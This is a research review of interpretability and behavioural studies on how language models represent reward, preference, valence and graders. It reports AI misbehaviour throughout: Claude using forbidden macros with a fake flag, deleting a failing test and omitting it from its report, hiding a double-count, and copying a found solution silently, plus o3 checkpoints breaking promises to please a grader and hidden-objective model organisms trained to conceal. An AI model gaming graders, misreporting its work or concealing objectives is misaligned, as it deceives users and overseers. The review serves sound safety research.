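For preference itself, the most detailed evidence comes from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered it two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that

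P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities have even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the model picks A about 84% of the time. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activations the model produced when reading that task alone. The predictions correlated 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks came from topics missing from the probe's training data.

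A probe could do this well by detecting the kinds of task that Gemma tends to choose. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. Prompts such as "You hate cheese" changed Gemma's choices. On tasks about the prompt's topic, the change in the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in behaviour. In a finer test, the prompts were ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which gave the character either an interest or a dislike. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

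Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma play an evil character. The probe normally scored completed harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones, but with the evil character it scored them 1.15 points above. With a similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of the conversation, the gap only narrowed, from 3.23 to 1.01 points. This test applied the same probe unchanged while the preferences reversed, which the toxicity experiments in the previous section did not do. However, Gilg and colleagues reversed the preferences with a prompt, not with training.

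*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the project, found only weak evidence that Gemma uses this direction. Steering moved choices by only about 17%, and only for pairs of tasks where Gemma was already undecided. The full paper found much stronger evidence. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while random directions had no effect.

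Much of the difference may be due to which layer the experimenters steered. The early report used a direction from layer 31, where the probe predicted best. In the full paper, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and was most effective at layer 23. So a weak result from steering at the layer where a probe best reads a quantity doesn't show that the model doesn't use that quantity. The steering effect may not generalize, however, since the same methods had no comparable effect on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

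These findings do not establish that the direction is a reward prediction. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, with average readings almost two standard deviations apart. The early report also found that a probe on the pretrained version of Gemma, which had never been trained to be an assistant, predicted the finished model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, so some of the information was present before the model received any reward.

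The utilities also compare tasks with each other, which training on reward mostly doesn't do, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't affect training. A model could reliably choose hard mathematics over small talk and still correctly expect lower scores on the mathematics.

### Valence before and after preference training

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied valence more directly. They built a direction by contrasting short passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as dread and frustration. The model then described visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and chose one to continue in. In the most careful version, the model wrote both sets of descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it reread the descriptions of one zone, and stopped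 before it chose. More positive steering made the model favour that zone, although the text was identical in every condition. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

One of these models, OLMo-2-32B, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. The valence directions from different checkpoints were almost the same, but steering barely affected the pretrained model's choices. The effect of steering grew mainly during DPO, then shrank slightly after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Berg and Kaiser compare this with the maze study, where training also used a direction that already existed. The pretrained model may simply have been bad at answering the question, since openly positive or negative descriptions hardly affected its choices either.

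Another of their experiments complicates the idea of functional welfare. They rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it read about her visits. In the three models they tested, this changed the model's own choice by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering its own visits. The model seems to have treated the induced state as a property of the place that bears on anyone's choice. If the maze axis is the same direction, "how well the system is doing" may be too specific a description, and "valence" would be a better one.

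### Do the directions coincide?

Nobody seems to have extracted reward, preference and valence directions from a single model and compared all three. Han and colleagues came closest by showing that their reward and punishment vectors align with positive and negative emotions. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) gives some reason to expect a broad overlap. It describes a single evaluative direction, which according to Gilg and colleagues controls a Qwen model's judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

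The behavioural evidence is mixed. Steering Gemma downwards along its preference direction made it refuse some harmless requests, as the punishment vector did in the maze-trained models. But steering a task's preference reading in the prompt almost completely determined Gemma's choice, while steering a word's value reading in the prompt had no such effect on Qwen3-8B. The results could differ because preference and value are different quantities, or just because the models and tasks were different.

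Gemma-3-27B is the only model that researchers steered in both the preference and the valence studies. Valence steering had no robust effect on its choices between zones. But Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31, outside the range where preference steering works well, so their result isn't enough to tell whether valence and preference are separate in this model.

The cosine similarity between the directions would be easy to compute but could be hard to interpret. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance, yet only 9% of one vector's squared length would lie along the other. A cosine near zero wouldn't prove that the directions carry different information, since Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that all predicted Gemma's preferences. The cosine also depends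 on how each direction is calculated, because a probe's weights can differ from a difference between averages even when both come from the same data.

Researchers could reduce that last problem by measuring every quantity with every method, as Campbell and Fiske recommend. They would also need examples where the quantities differ. If a model has written an excellent sad story for a grader that rewards good writing, predicted reward should be high and the text's valence low. If the model also tends to avoid writing sad stories when it has a choice, a preference reading should be low too, and only the reward direction should give a high reading.

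## Grader awareness inside Claude models during training

The directions in the maze, preference and valence studies all seemed to track how well something was going. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found signs of an internal state that concerns a grader instead. While Claude writes code during reinforcement learning, its activations sometimes carry information about a grader, even when it writes nothing about one. Anthropic calls this unverbalized grader awareness and describes the evidence in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

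### Turning activations into words

Most of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which combines two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives the activation at a single token and writes a short explanation of it. The other is used to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate, so a good explanation has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as training Claude to explain its own activations.

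This training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, warns that NLAs can hallucinate. An explanation that mentions a grader is a sign that the model associates its situation with graders, but it doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about a grader or acting on what it knows.

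The first examples came two months earlier, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the phenomenon as rare. In one training task, Claude had to avoid macros, Python and scripts. It used macros anyway, and set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to True at the top of its script. The NLA's explanations at that point included "possibly to cheat detection", and others mentioned what the grader was likely to check.

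In the other task, Claude had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, and it didn't mention the deletion in its final report. The explanations included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", and the explanations for about 10% of tokens referred to a grader. The prompt stated that most of Claude's reward depended on the failing tests, so Claude didn't have to infer that a grader existed. Anthropic did not test whether grader awareness affected what Claude did in either task.

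### Measuring it across training

For Mythos 5, Anthropic moved from examples to a systematic measurement. It studied coding environments, each of which is a collection of training tasks with its own way of assigning reward. For each transcript, the procedure was to

1. pick 50 random tokens from the text Claude had written
2. run the NLA on the activations at those tokens
3. judge whether each explanation showed grader awareness
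4. give another Claude model these explanations, the text around them, and a summary of the transcript and its environment, and ask for a verdict on the whole transcript.

The verdict also distinguishes nominal awareness, which is just an association with the existence of a grader, from exploitative awareness, in which the explanations suggest Claude is considering how the grader will interpret its actions.

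The fourth step matters because the NLA can make a mistake at any of the 50 tokens. If it wrongly mentioned a grader at 1 token in 100, and these errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would contain at least one false mention. The Claude model that gives the verdict can reject such mentions, but it also reads a summary of the environment. It may accept a doubtful explanation too easily if that summary shows that a language model grades Claude's style there.

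Anthropic had separately classified environments by how likely they were to encourage Claude to exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost nowhere else, so the measure passed a known-groups test. However, the groups also differ in their prompts and objectives, and the result alone doesn't show which difference the NLA detected.

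As a check, Anthropic built five probes without using the NLA. It recorded the model's activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions of the sentence. These added that the code was part of a training episode, that someone would grade its correctness or style, that the judge would be a language model, or that the style exploited that judge. The difference between the short sentence's activation and each longer one's gave a probe direction. Activations from high-risk environments lay closer to these directions than activations from low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, activations from transcripts that the NLA procedure had classified as grader-aware also lay closer to these directions than activations from the other transcripts.

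Anthropic also tried a third method, sparse autoencoders, but couldn't measure grader awareness with it, either because the autoencoders contained no suitable features or because its procedure for interpreting the features was inadequate. Anthropic suggests this happened because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. If so, a single direction is also less likely to capture it.

### Changes over training and in deployment

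During training, both kinds of awareness increased in the high-risk environments, nominal awareness more than exploitative. So did the number of transcripts in which Claude's written reasoning referred to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain, though this was much rarer.

Two later cards cover newer models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their measures are too different for the rates to be comparable:

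| Model | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | NLA explanations of two training transcripts | References to a grader at about 10% of tokens in one |
| Mythos 5 (June) | NLA explanations of 50 tokens per coding transcript | Concentrated in high-risk environments, and rising during training |
| Opus 5 (July) | NLA explanations of transcripts already flagged as concerning | A graded task is one of six main themes |
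| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Another Claude model reads what Mythos 5.1 wrote during training | Present in most long agentic coding episodes from the start, and roughly constant |

The figures for Mythos 5.1 cover awareness that the model put into words, excluding cases where the prompt mentioned a grader. The rate was only about 5% in environments for alignment and for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In agentic coding, where the model uses tools over many steps, awareness was already common when reinforcement learning began, so the model must have acquired much of it earlier.

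Anthropic also analysed long and short episodes separately for Mythos 5.1, because longer episodes contained more grader awareness and episode lengths changed during training. It doesn't describe a similar control for Mythos 5, so longer episodes might explain part of the rise in that model's grader awareness. The rise would otherwise fit Turner's argument, because a model that already has the concept of a grader, and scores better by using it, should come to use it more.

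Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using Mythos 5, which helps rule out that the NLA mentions graders whenever Claude writes code. But real work differs from training tasks in many ways, so Anthropic also edited some training prompts to look more like real use, with more realistic user messages and elements of the software that surrounds Claude in deployment. The edits reduced NLA-measured awareness only modestly. Claude may still have recognised the tasks as training, or the NLA may have been responding to something the edits hadn't changed.

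### Steering against the grader

These results are correlations, so Anthropic tested whether grader awareness affects behaviour. It looked at three habits that Claude often showed in coding tasks:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

It then made three steering vectors from pairs of prompts like those behind the probes. In each pair, one prompt described the Assistant simply as writing code. The other said that someone would grade the code in a training environment, that the Assistant was exploiting a language-model judge, or that it was using a style that exploits such a judge. A control vector came from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

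Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness at every layer, on a random sample of tasks from high-risk environments. It kept the steering weak enough to have a negligible effect on output quality. It followed the method of related experiments, in which each vector was about 1% as long as an average activation in the middle layer. All three habits became less common in the text Claude wrote for users. The reward for Claude's behaviour also fell, most of all with the most specific vector. The content of the solutions and how Claude implemented them seemed mostly unaffected, although Anthropic didn't quantify this.

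A fall in reward is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger here because the model still wrote coherent text and the habits that changed were ones that graders seem to have encouraged. So an internal state connected with grading probably influences how Claude presents its work.

It is less clear that the influence works through an expectation of being graded. One vector came from a prompt about a *style* that exploits a judge, so subtracting it might suppress that style directly, just as subtracting a vector for formal writing would make a letter less formal whether or not the model expected anyone to mark it. Similar vectors do carry unintended content. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* examines a vector that contrasts automated and human graders, and reports that the automated end is associated with a lot of code formatting and vocabulary about robots and computers,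 and the human end with words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly."

Comparison with a single control vector is also weak evidence. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being evaluated, it used five unrelated control vectors. Their effects on misaligned behaviour were similar to or smaller than the clearest effect from an evaluation vector.

Editing the prompts reduced the same habits and the training reward, but barely changed how often the NLA found grader awareness. This suggests that grader awareness is only part of the explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges that other features of the training prompts must also affect these habits.

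### Knowing of a grader and predicting its score

If the NLA and steering results are broadly right, Mythos 5 has a representation of the grader that affects its behaviour. This representation is closer to the training process than one of correctness or valence, because the grader assigns the reward.

A model can represent that a grader exists without predicting its score, which would require an internal state that differs between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. Anthropic measured how often explanations referred to graders but didn't report whether any internal quantity predicted the scores of individual outputs.

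The procedure could also classify a transcript as unaware of a grader even though the model had estimated its reward. This would happen if the model accurately predicted that its code would pass every test, but the NLA described its state only as confidence in the solution.

Some exploitative explanations come close to predictions. In an expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and point out the overlap, but its final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. According to Anthropic, the NLA's explanations included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention grading. If these explanations are accurate, Claude was estimating how one choice would affect its score.

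Researchers could test this by collecting many attempts at the same task and sorting them by whether their explanations predict leniency or a penalty. If the attempts that predict leniency scored higher, even among equally correct answers, that would be some evidence of an internal score estimate.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an experiment in which an NLA's explanation included specific information about reward. When a user asked for an odd integer, Claude always gave one. When researchers added a system prompt containing a reward function that favoured even integers, Claude almost always gave an even one, without mentioning reward in its written reasoning. However, the NLA's explanation at the end of the system prompt did mention that even numbers earned reward.

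The researchers replaced every "reward" in that explanation with "penalty" and reconstructed the activation from the edited text. Steering the model with the resulting difference at a single token switched its answer from even to odd. So an activation can carry information about what a grader favours, and changing that information can change the answer.

This is still a representation of a rule. A score estimate would also have to change with the answer, for example by being higher after Claude wrote 4 than after it wrote 3. The rule also came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that Claude had stored anything about the reward it received in training. Behavioural tests can address the separate question of whether a model changes its behaviour when it learns that a grader's preferences have changed.

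### Graded, tested or just careful?

Even the more modest claim, that Claude represents a grader, needs discriminant validity. The most obvious rival explanation is awareness of being tested. Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos 5 using simulated scenarios in which another model tests Claude's behaviour. It used the NLA and probes, and also asked Claude directly how likely the conversation was to be an evaluation. All three methods distinguished tests from real use and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but their readings correlated only weakly across transcripts.

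Two measures can both pass a known-groups test and still correlate weakly. For example, two measures might each average one within-group standard deviation higher in the first of two equal groups of transcripts. If they are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate only 0.2 across all the transcripts. Anthropic suggests that its methods may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or flawed. The same could be true of its measures of grader awareness, for which it reports differences between groups but does not report correlations.

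NLA explanations also seem to describe situations outside training in terms of training rewards. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave emotional support to a user who had become dependent on it. Anthropic reports that one explanation called this a "reward-model scoring example", but the conversation was a test of behaviour, not a training episode. Anthropic also found speculation about a grader when Opus 5, outside training, used a forbidden command to fetch a web page. If one internal state covers training graders, safety tests and any other kind of scrutiny, "expects someone to check this" would describe it better than "represents the training grader".

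An activation that seems to encode a grader might instead encode a flaw in the task. Mythos 5 once found the reference solution to a coding task in the project's version history and used it without telling the user. Anthropic quotes an explanation that contrasted "good engineering practice" with "matching the grader". Since the flaw and the grader appeared together, the example can't show which of them the activation encoded. A useful comparison would be a real user's project that contained a finished solution, with nobody scoring the result. The activation should still appear there if it encodes the opportunity to cheat, but not if it encodes a grader.

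The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is ordinary attention to requirements. A programmer who thinks about what hidden tests will check is often just thinking about what the code should do. Claude's habit of saying it followed instructions could likewise come from paying close attention to them. None of the prompts used to build the probes describes work with strict requirements but no grader. Adding one, such as a prompt about writing code for a customer with strict style rules, would let researchers measure how much of the signal comes from requirements alone.

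### When Claude interprets Claude

Campbell and Fiske warned that two ratings can agree because the same person made them. In this case, Claude writes the transcript, a copy of Claude describes the activations in words, and another Claude model judges whether the transcript shows grader awareness. All three have probably learned from similar text that artificial-looking coding tasks tend to come from training and that training involves graders. If the activation encodes only "artificial coding task", the copy might add a grader to its description, and the judge might accept the description because it learned the same association.

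*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues, about an earlier card, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Repeated mentions of a concept within one transcript don't remove this problem, because the activations share the same context, and a verbalizer that misreads the context once may misread it the same way many times. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, nevertheless counts consistent mentions at different positions as solid evidence.

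The probes and the steering experiment are valuable because no language model interprets the activations. But the probes used the same 50 tokens from each transcript as the NLA, and the experimenters wrote the prompts with the concept of a grader already in mind.

Two easy steps could reduce the shared variance. A judge from another developer could read the explanations without knowing which environment they came from. Researchers could also replace "grader" with "customer" in an explanation and check whether the reconstructed activation moves further from the real one. If it doesn't, the verbalizer probably added the word "grader" itself.

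Outsiders can't do any of this for Mythos 5, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, its training environments or their rewards. The text of the card gives the direction of each steering effect but not its size, and describes only in general terms how Anthropic decided which environments were high-risk. Anthropic also ran the grader-awareness analyses on another version of Mythos 5, and warns that the differences from the final model could significantly affect the results. Anthropic has released its code for NLAs and an interactive tool for exploring NLAs on several open models. Other researchers can therefore test whether the method detects a grader in a model whose training they control, but they can't check what Anthropic found in Claude.

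## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Anthropic has no independent record of what Claude believes about its graders, so it can't check how often the NLA's explanations are right. Other researchers have avoided this problem by choosing the belief themselves. They teach a model that its grader rewards something arbitrary, such as double quotation marks in code, and then look for effects on its activations or behaviour.

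### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from Anthropic, introduced a model of this kind. The researchers taught it that reward models have strange biases, trained it to exploit those biases without admitting it, and asked four teams to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw.

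The first stage trained Llama on synthetic documents, which presented 52 fictional reward-model biases as fact. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The second stage was DPO. Each response's reward was the number of applicable biases it exploited, as counted by a language model. For each prompt, Llama learned to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest-scoring ones. A final round of DPO taught it to hide its objective when questioned.

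This reward is useful for testing validity because it has little to do with the properties that usually correlate with reward. Adding chocolate to an onion soup recipe doesn't make the text more correct or more cheerful, so a feature that tracks the chocolate count is unlikely to be detecting correctness or positive tone.

Llama also seems to have learned more than a list of rewarded habits. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five of the biases out of the DPO data, so Llama knew about them only from the documents. DPO still made it exploit those five more often. Training it to imitate high-scoring responses made it exploit them less often, perhaps because the filtering had missed some responses in which Llama could have exploited one of the five but didn't.

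The researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama to examine the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of these was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. It was also active in the synthetic documents, at descriptions of the biases and mentions of the fictional Oxford study said to have discovered them. The researchers infer that the model had connected its exploitation of the biases with what it had learned from the documents about reward models.

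That guess is reasonable, but the feature could also encode "something from those documents". In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers picked it out after seeing what it responded to, and they don't report ablating it. A good control would be another copy of Llama taught the same habits, but presented as a publisher's house style with no mention of reward. If the feature also became active in that copy, it wouldn't be specific to reward models. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up, found that some features linked to the model's concealment came from its training, but others reflected language patterns the original Llama already had.

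A behavioural test came closer to this control. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that a reward model preferred something, such as bullet points. Other versions attributed the preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. In the original Anthropic model, built on Claude Haiku, the tendency to favour the reward model's preference over the others grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama replication it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. So there is only weak evidence that the Llama model, the one outsiders can study, treats a reward model's preferences differently from anyone else's.

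Knowing which responses exploit a bias also lets researchers score methods for detecting it. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the replicated model extra weights that switch on after it answers, and trained them to review the answer honestly. Although the training examples contained none of the planted biases, the best version flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited one and only 4.7% of the clean ones. The original Llama, which had never read the documents, flagged 46.1% of the exploitative responses from their text alone, so the detections can't all be credited to hidden knowledge. This baseline may be too low, because the original Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer. But the trained model's reviews often named the fictional bias behind a response, which is hard to do without knowing about it.

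Planted beliefs may be unusually easy to find, though. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an automated auditor various tools for discovering them. Among models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that use activations raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference when it had learned the behaviour from example conversations. A belief about graders that a model picked up during reinforcement learning might be harder to find than one learned in either of these ways.

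### Why one authority wasn't enough

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, set out to measure whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes models act on what they think graders reward. Studying a model with a planted objective can't answer this question. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They change that belief and measure how much the behaviour changes to match.

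The researchers used synthetic documents to change what the model believed its grader rewards, and the tasks that followed did not mention the grader's preference. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simplest, but a model might not believe an odd claim about quotation marks, or it might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents describe only what someone prefers, never how AI models respond, because a model could otherwise copy the behaviour it had read about.

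The researchers chose three matters of Python style with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. In the first version of the experiment, the documents described the preference of one authority at a time, such as the grader or the developer's leadership. They tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority. It didn't work, because each model changed its style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

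The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read documents in which European law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that wants only to help its user could do the same, since it might reasonably assume that graders reward what users like. Its behaviour would then match the grader's preference even though it had no interest in the grader.

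To solve this, the researchers train one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. Each copy should then shift toward the style it was taught users prefer if it serves users, or toward the grader's preferred style if it serves the grader. The researchers call this method contrastive synthetic document finetuning. Each side of the conflict gets about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens.

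The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. EU law was a control, based on fictional regulations such as a "Digital Code Clarity Act", which should have little influence on a model writing a short Python function. Comparing EU law with users or leadership also shows how large a gap can arise between two authorities when neither is a grader.

### The log-odds gap

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs that use style f after a copy has learned that the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative. Let R(G_¬f, D_f) be the share after a copy has learned the reverse. The measure is

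Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of programs and the second in 20%, Δ is 2.20 − (−1.39), or about 3.6. A positive Δ means the grader has more influence than the other authority.

The logarithm adjusts for the limited room for change in styles that the model already uses nearly always or nearly never. A style's rate can't rise far from 95%, so a difference in percentages would understate the effect. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% counts as 0.16. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite result, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

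Δ compares two authorities, so a value of zero could mean that the model ignores both or that it gives both a great deal of weight.

### Testing the measure on known groups

To check whether the measure identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One learned to please graders, one learned to please users, and one learned to please OpenAI's leadership. For each one, they told gpt-oss-120b whom to please in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts that pleased that authority. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts to present pleasing that authority as the model's own aim, and trained the model to imitate the results.

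Each organism was given four sets of coding tasks in which its target's style preference conflicted with that of each of the other three authorities in turn. Averaged over the three styles, 33 of the 36 differences in style use favoured the target. On one set of short Python tasks, the grader organism used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than in the reverse case.

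All three failures involved the organism trained to please users and documents that set users against the grader. The researchers attribute the failures to the organism rather than the measure. They point out that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. They also say that this organism learned its role least well, but the evidence is mixed. Asked directly whom it optimised for, it named its target 82% of the time, compared with 94% and 99% for the others. But in held-out tasks where the authorities disagreed, it sided with its target 72% of the time, slightly more often than the others. The measure may be better at detecting a shift between authorities than at identifying which one a model puts first.

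The organisms are also fairly easy cases, because their reasoning identifies whom they are trying to please. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an auditor without access to activations did much better on organisms whose reasoning mentioned their planted bias (rank correlation 0.79). A known-groups test is more convincing when the difference between the groups is less obvious from their reasoning.

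Two models from Redwood Research provided a test of that kind. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, and their documents never mention such cheating. On the short Python tasks, the average gap in the use of comprehensions between the grader and the other authorities was

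| Model | Before training on hackable tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi did. However, the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. The other two styles showed the same trend on these tasks, but Kimi's results on the remaining sets of tasks were less consistent.

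### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every style, pair of authorities and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps among the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four original sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

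A style preference is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, a model can finish its work only with a certain file-editing tool, and can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
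|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that a grader would run the unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

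Unlike the style experiments, this experiment had no control that set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader. If later training made the model respond more strongly to anything it had read about honesty, that lean would have grown without any change specific to graders.

### Discriminant validity under another name

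Most of Højmark and colleagues' controls are tests of discriminant validity, though they don't describe them that way. Users and leadership serve as the similar constructs that Campbell and Fiske recommend including, and EU law serves as a more distant one. The three styles serve as different methods. In the three organisms, an authority that had a large advantage on one style usually had a large advantage on the others, with most correlations close to 1. But each correlation uses only three pairs of authorities. The styles also share a document-writing recipe and a set of coding tasks, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity.

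The researchers also consider other explanations for the rise during o3's training:

| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints follow any authority more | Pairs without a grader | Changed much less |
| Later checkpoints reason for longer | Compare answers with reasoning of similar length | Rise remains |
| Later checkpoints recall the documents more often | Keep only answers whose reasoning recalls them correctly | Average rise remains, but few early answers qualify |
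| Later checkpoints find the grader documents more believable than the others | Ask checkpoints to rate the documents | Ratings fell slightly for all authorities |
| Graders are more closely associated with code than the other authorities are | Set the grader against Python's official style guide | Not yet run |

The last row matters because a model that becomes better at programming may think more about everything connected with code, including graders. The researchers reply that the rise also appears in tasks built around ethical conflicts. But the model still had to write Python in those tasks, and the measure was based on the style of that code.

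In the four original sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints' reasoning often mentioned the grader's preference but almost never another authority's. If a model recalls only the grader's preference, the conflict the experimenters set up disappears, and belief transfer becomes possible again. The model might use single quotes because the grader prefers them, or because it assumes its user does too. The check on correct recall doesn't settle this, since an answer qualifies if its reasoning recalls just one of the two preferences.

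Selective recall could also be a sign of reward-seeking. The organism trained to please leadership correctly recalled the EU law preference only 27% of the time. This rose to 100% when the researchers retrained it on the EU documents without the competing ones. So the organism could learn the fact but tended to answer with what its favoured authority wanted. The o3 checkpoints may neglect users and leadership for the same reason, or coding tasks may just remind them of graders.

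### Limits of the measure

The results come from one reinforcement learning run and mostly from short programming tasks. Nearly every rate was measured on only one finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, the final rates differed by only 4 points, but any two copies shared more than 80% of their documents.

Differences between the documents could also affect the results. One authority's documents might be more persuasive, or might use words that come up more often in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues argue that these differences can't explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint reads the same documents. That holds only if the differences affect all checkpoints equally, and they might not, because reinforcement learning on code could make a model more receptive to documents about code graders.

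The finetuning may alter the preference it is meant to reveal. The three organisms sided with their target in about 70% of held-out conflicts before finetuning on the documents and in 37% to 46% afterwards, although the target was still clearly the favourite.

Finding no gap would be hard to interpret, since the documents may not have changed the belief deeply enough. In a related failure described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in training tasks as acceptable because it helps developers fix them. The documents didn't prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to cheat for reward. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own method repeatedly before the models used the information in their documents.

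For claims about representation, the most important limitation is that the measure doesn't locate an internal state, such as a direction or a feature. The code's style depends on which false belief the documents taught, so something in the network must carry that belief and influence the code. This is behavioural evidence for two of Harding's criteria, use and misrepresentation. But the belief is about a general preference, not the score of a particular answer, and the model learned it from text rather than from the training reward that shaped its weights. The researchers' definition of a grader also includes safety tests and deployment monitors, which assign no training reward.

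### Agreement with other measures

Højmark and colleagues tried a second measure on the early and late o3 checkpoints. They stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt and asked the model to think about them. When they also told the model whom to please, the measure identified the right authority, so the procedure seems to work. Without that instruction, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did so no more consistently than the early one. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps in most versions of the prompt.

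The researchers think the prompt-based measure is the faulty one, because later checkpoints reason more about being tested. They also found that the late checkpoint generally follows prompt instructions less well, which would shrink its gaps. Both explanations are plausible. Another model, GPT-5.5, leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but slightly away from it when the researchers added a short tag suggesting a hidden test, which shows how fragile the prompt-based measure can be.

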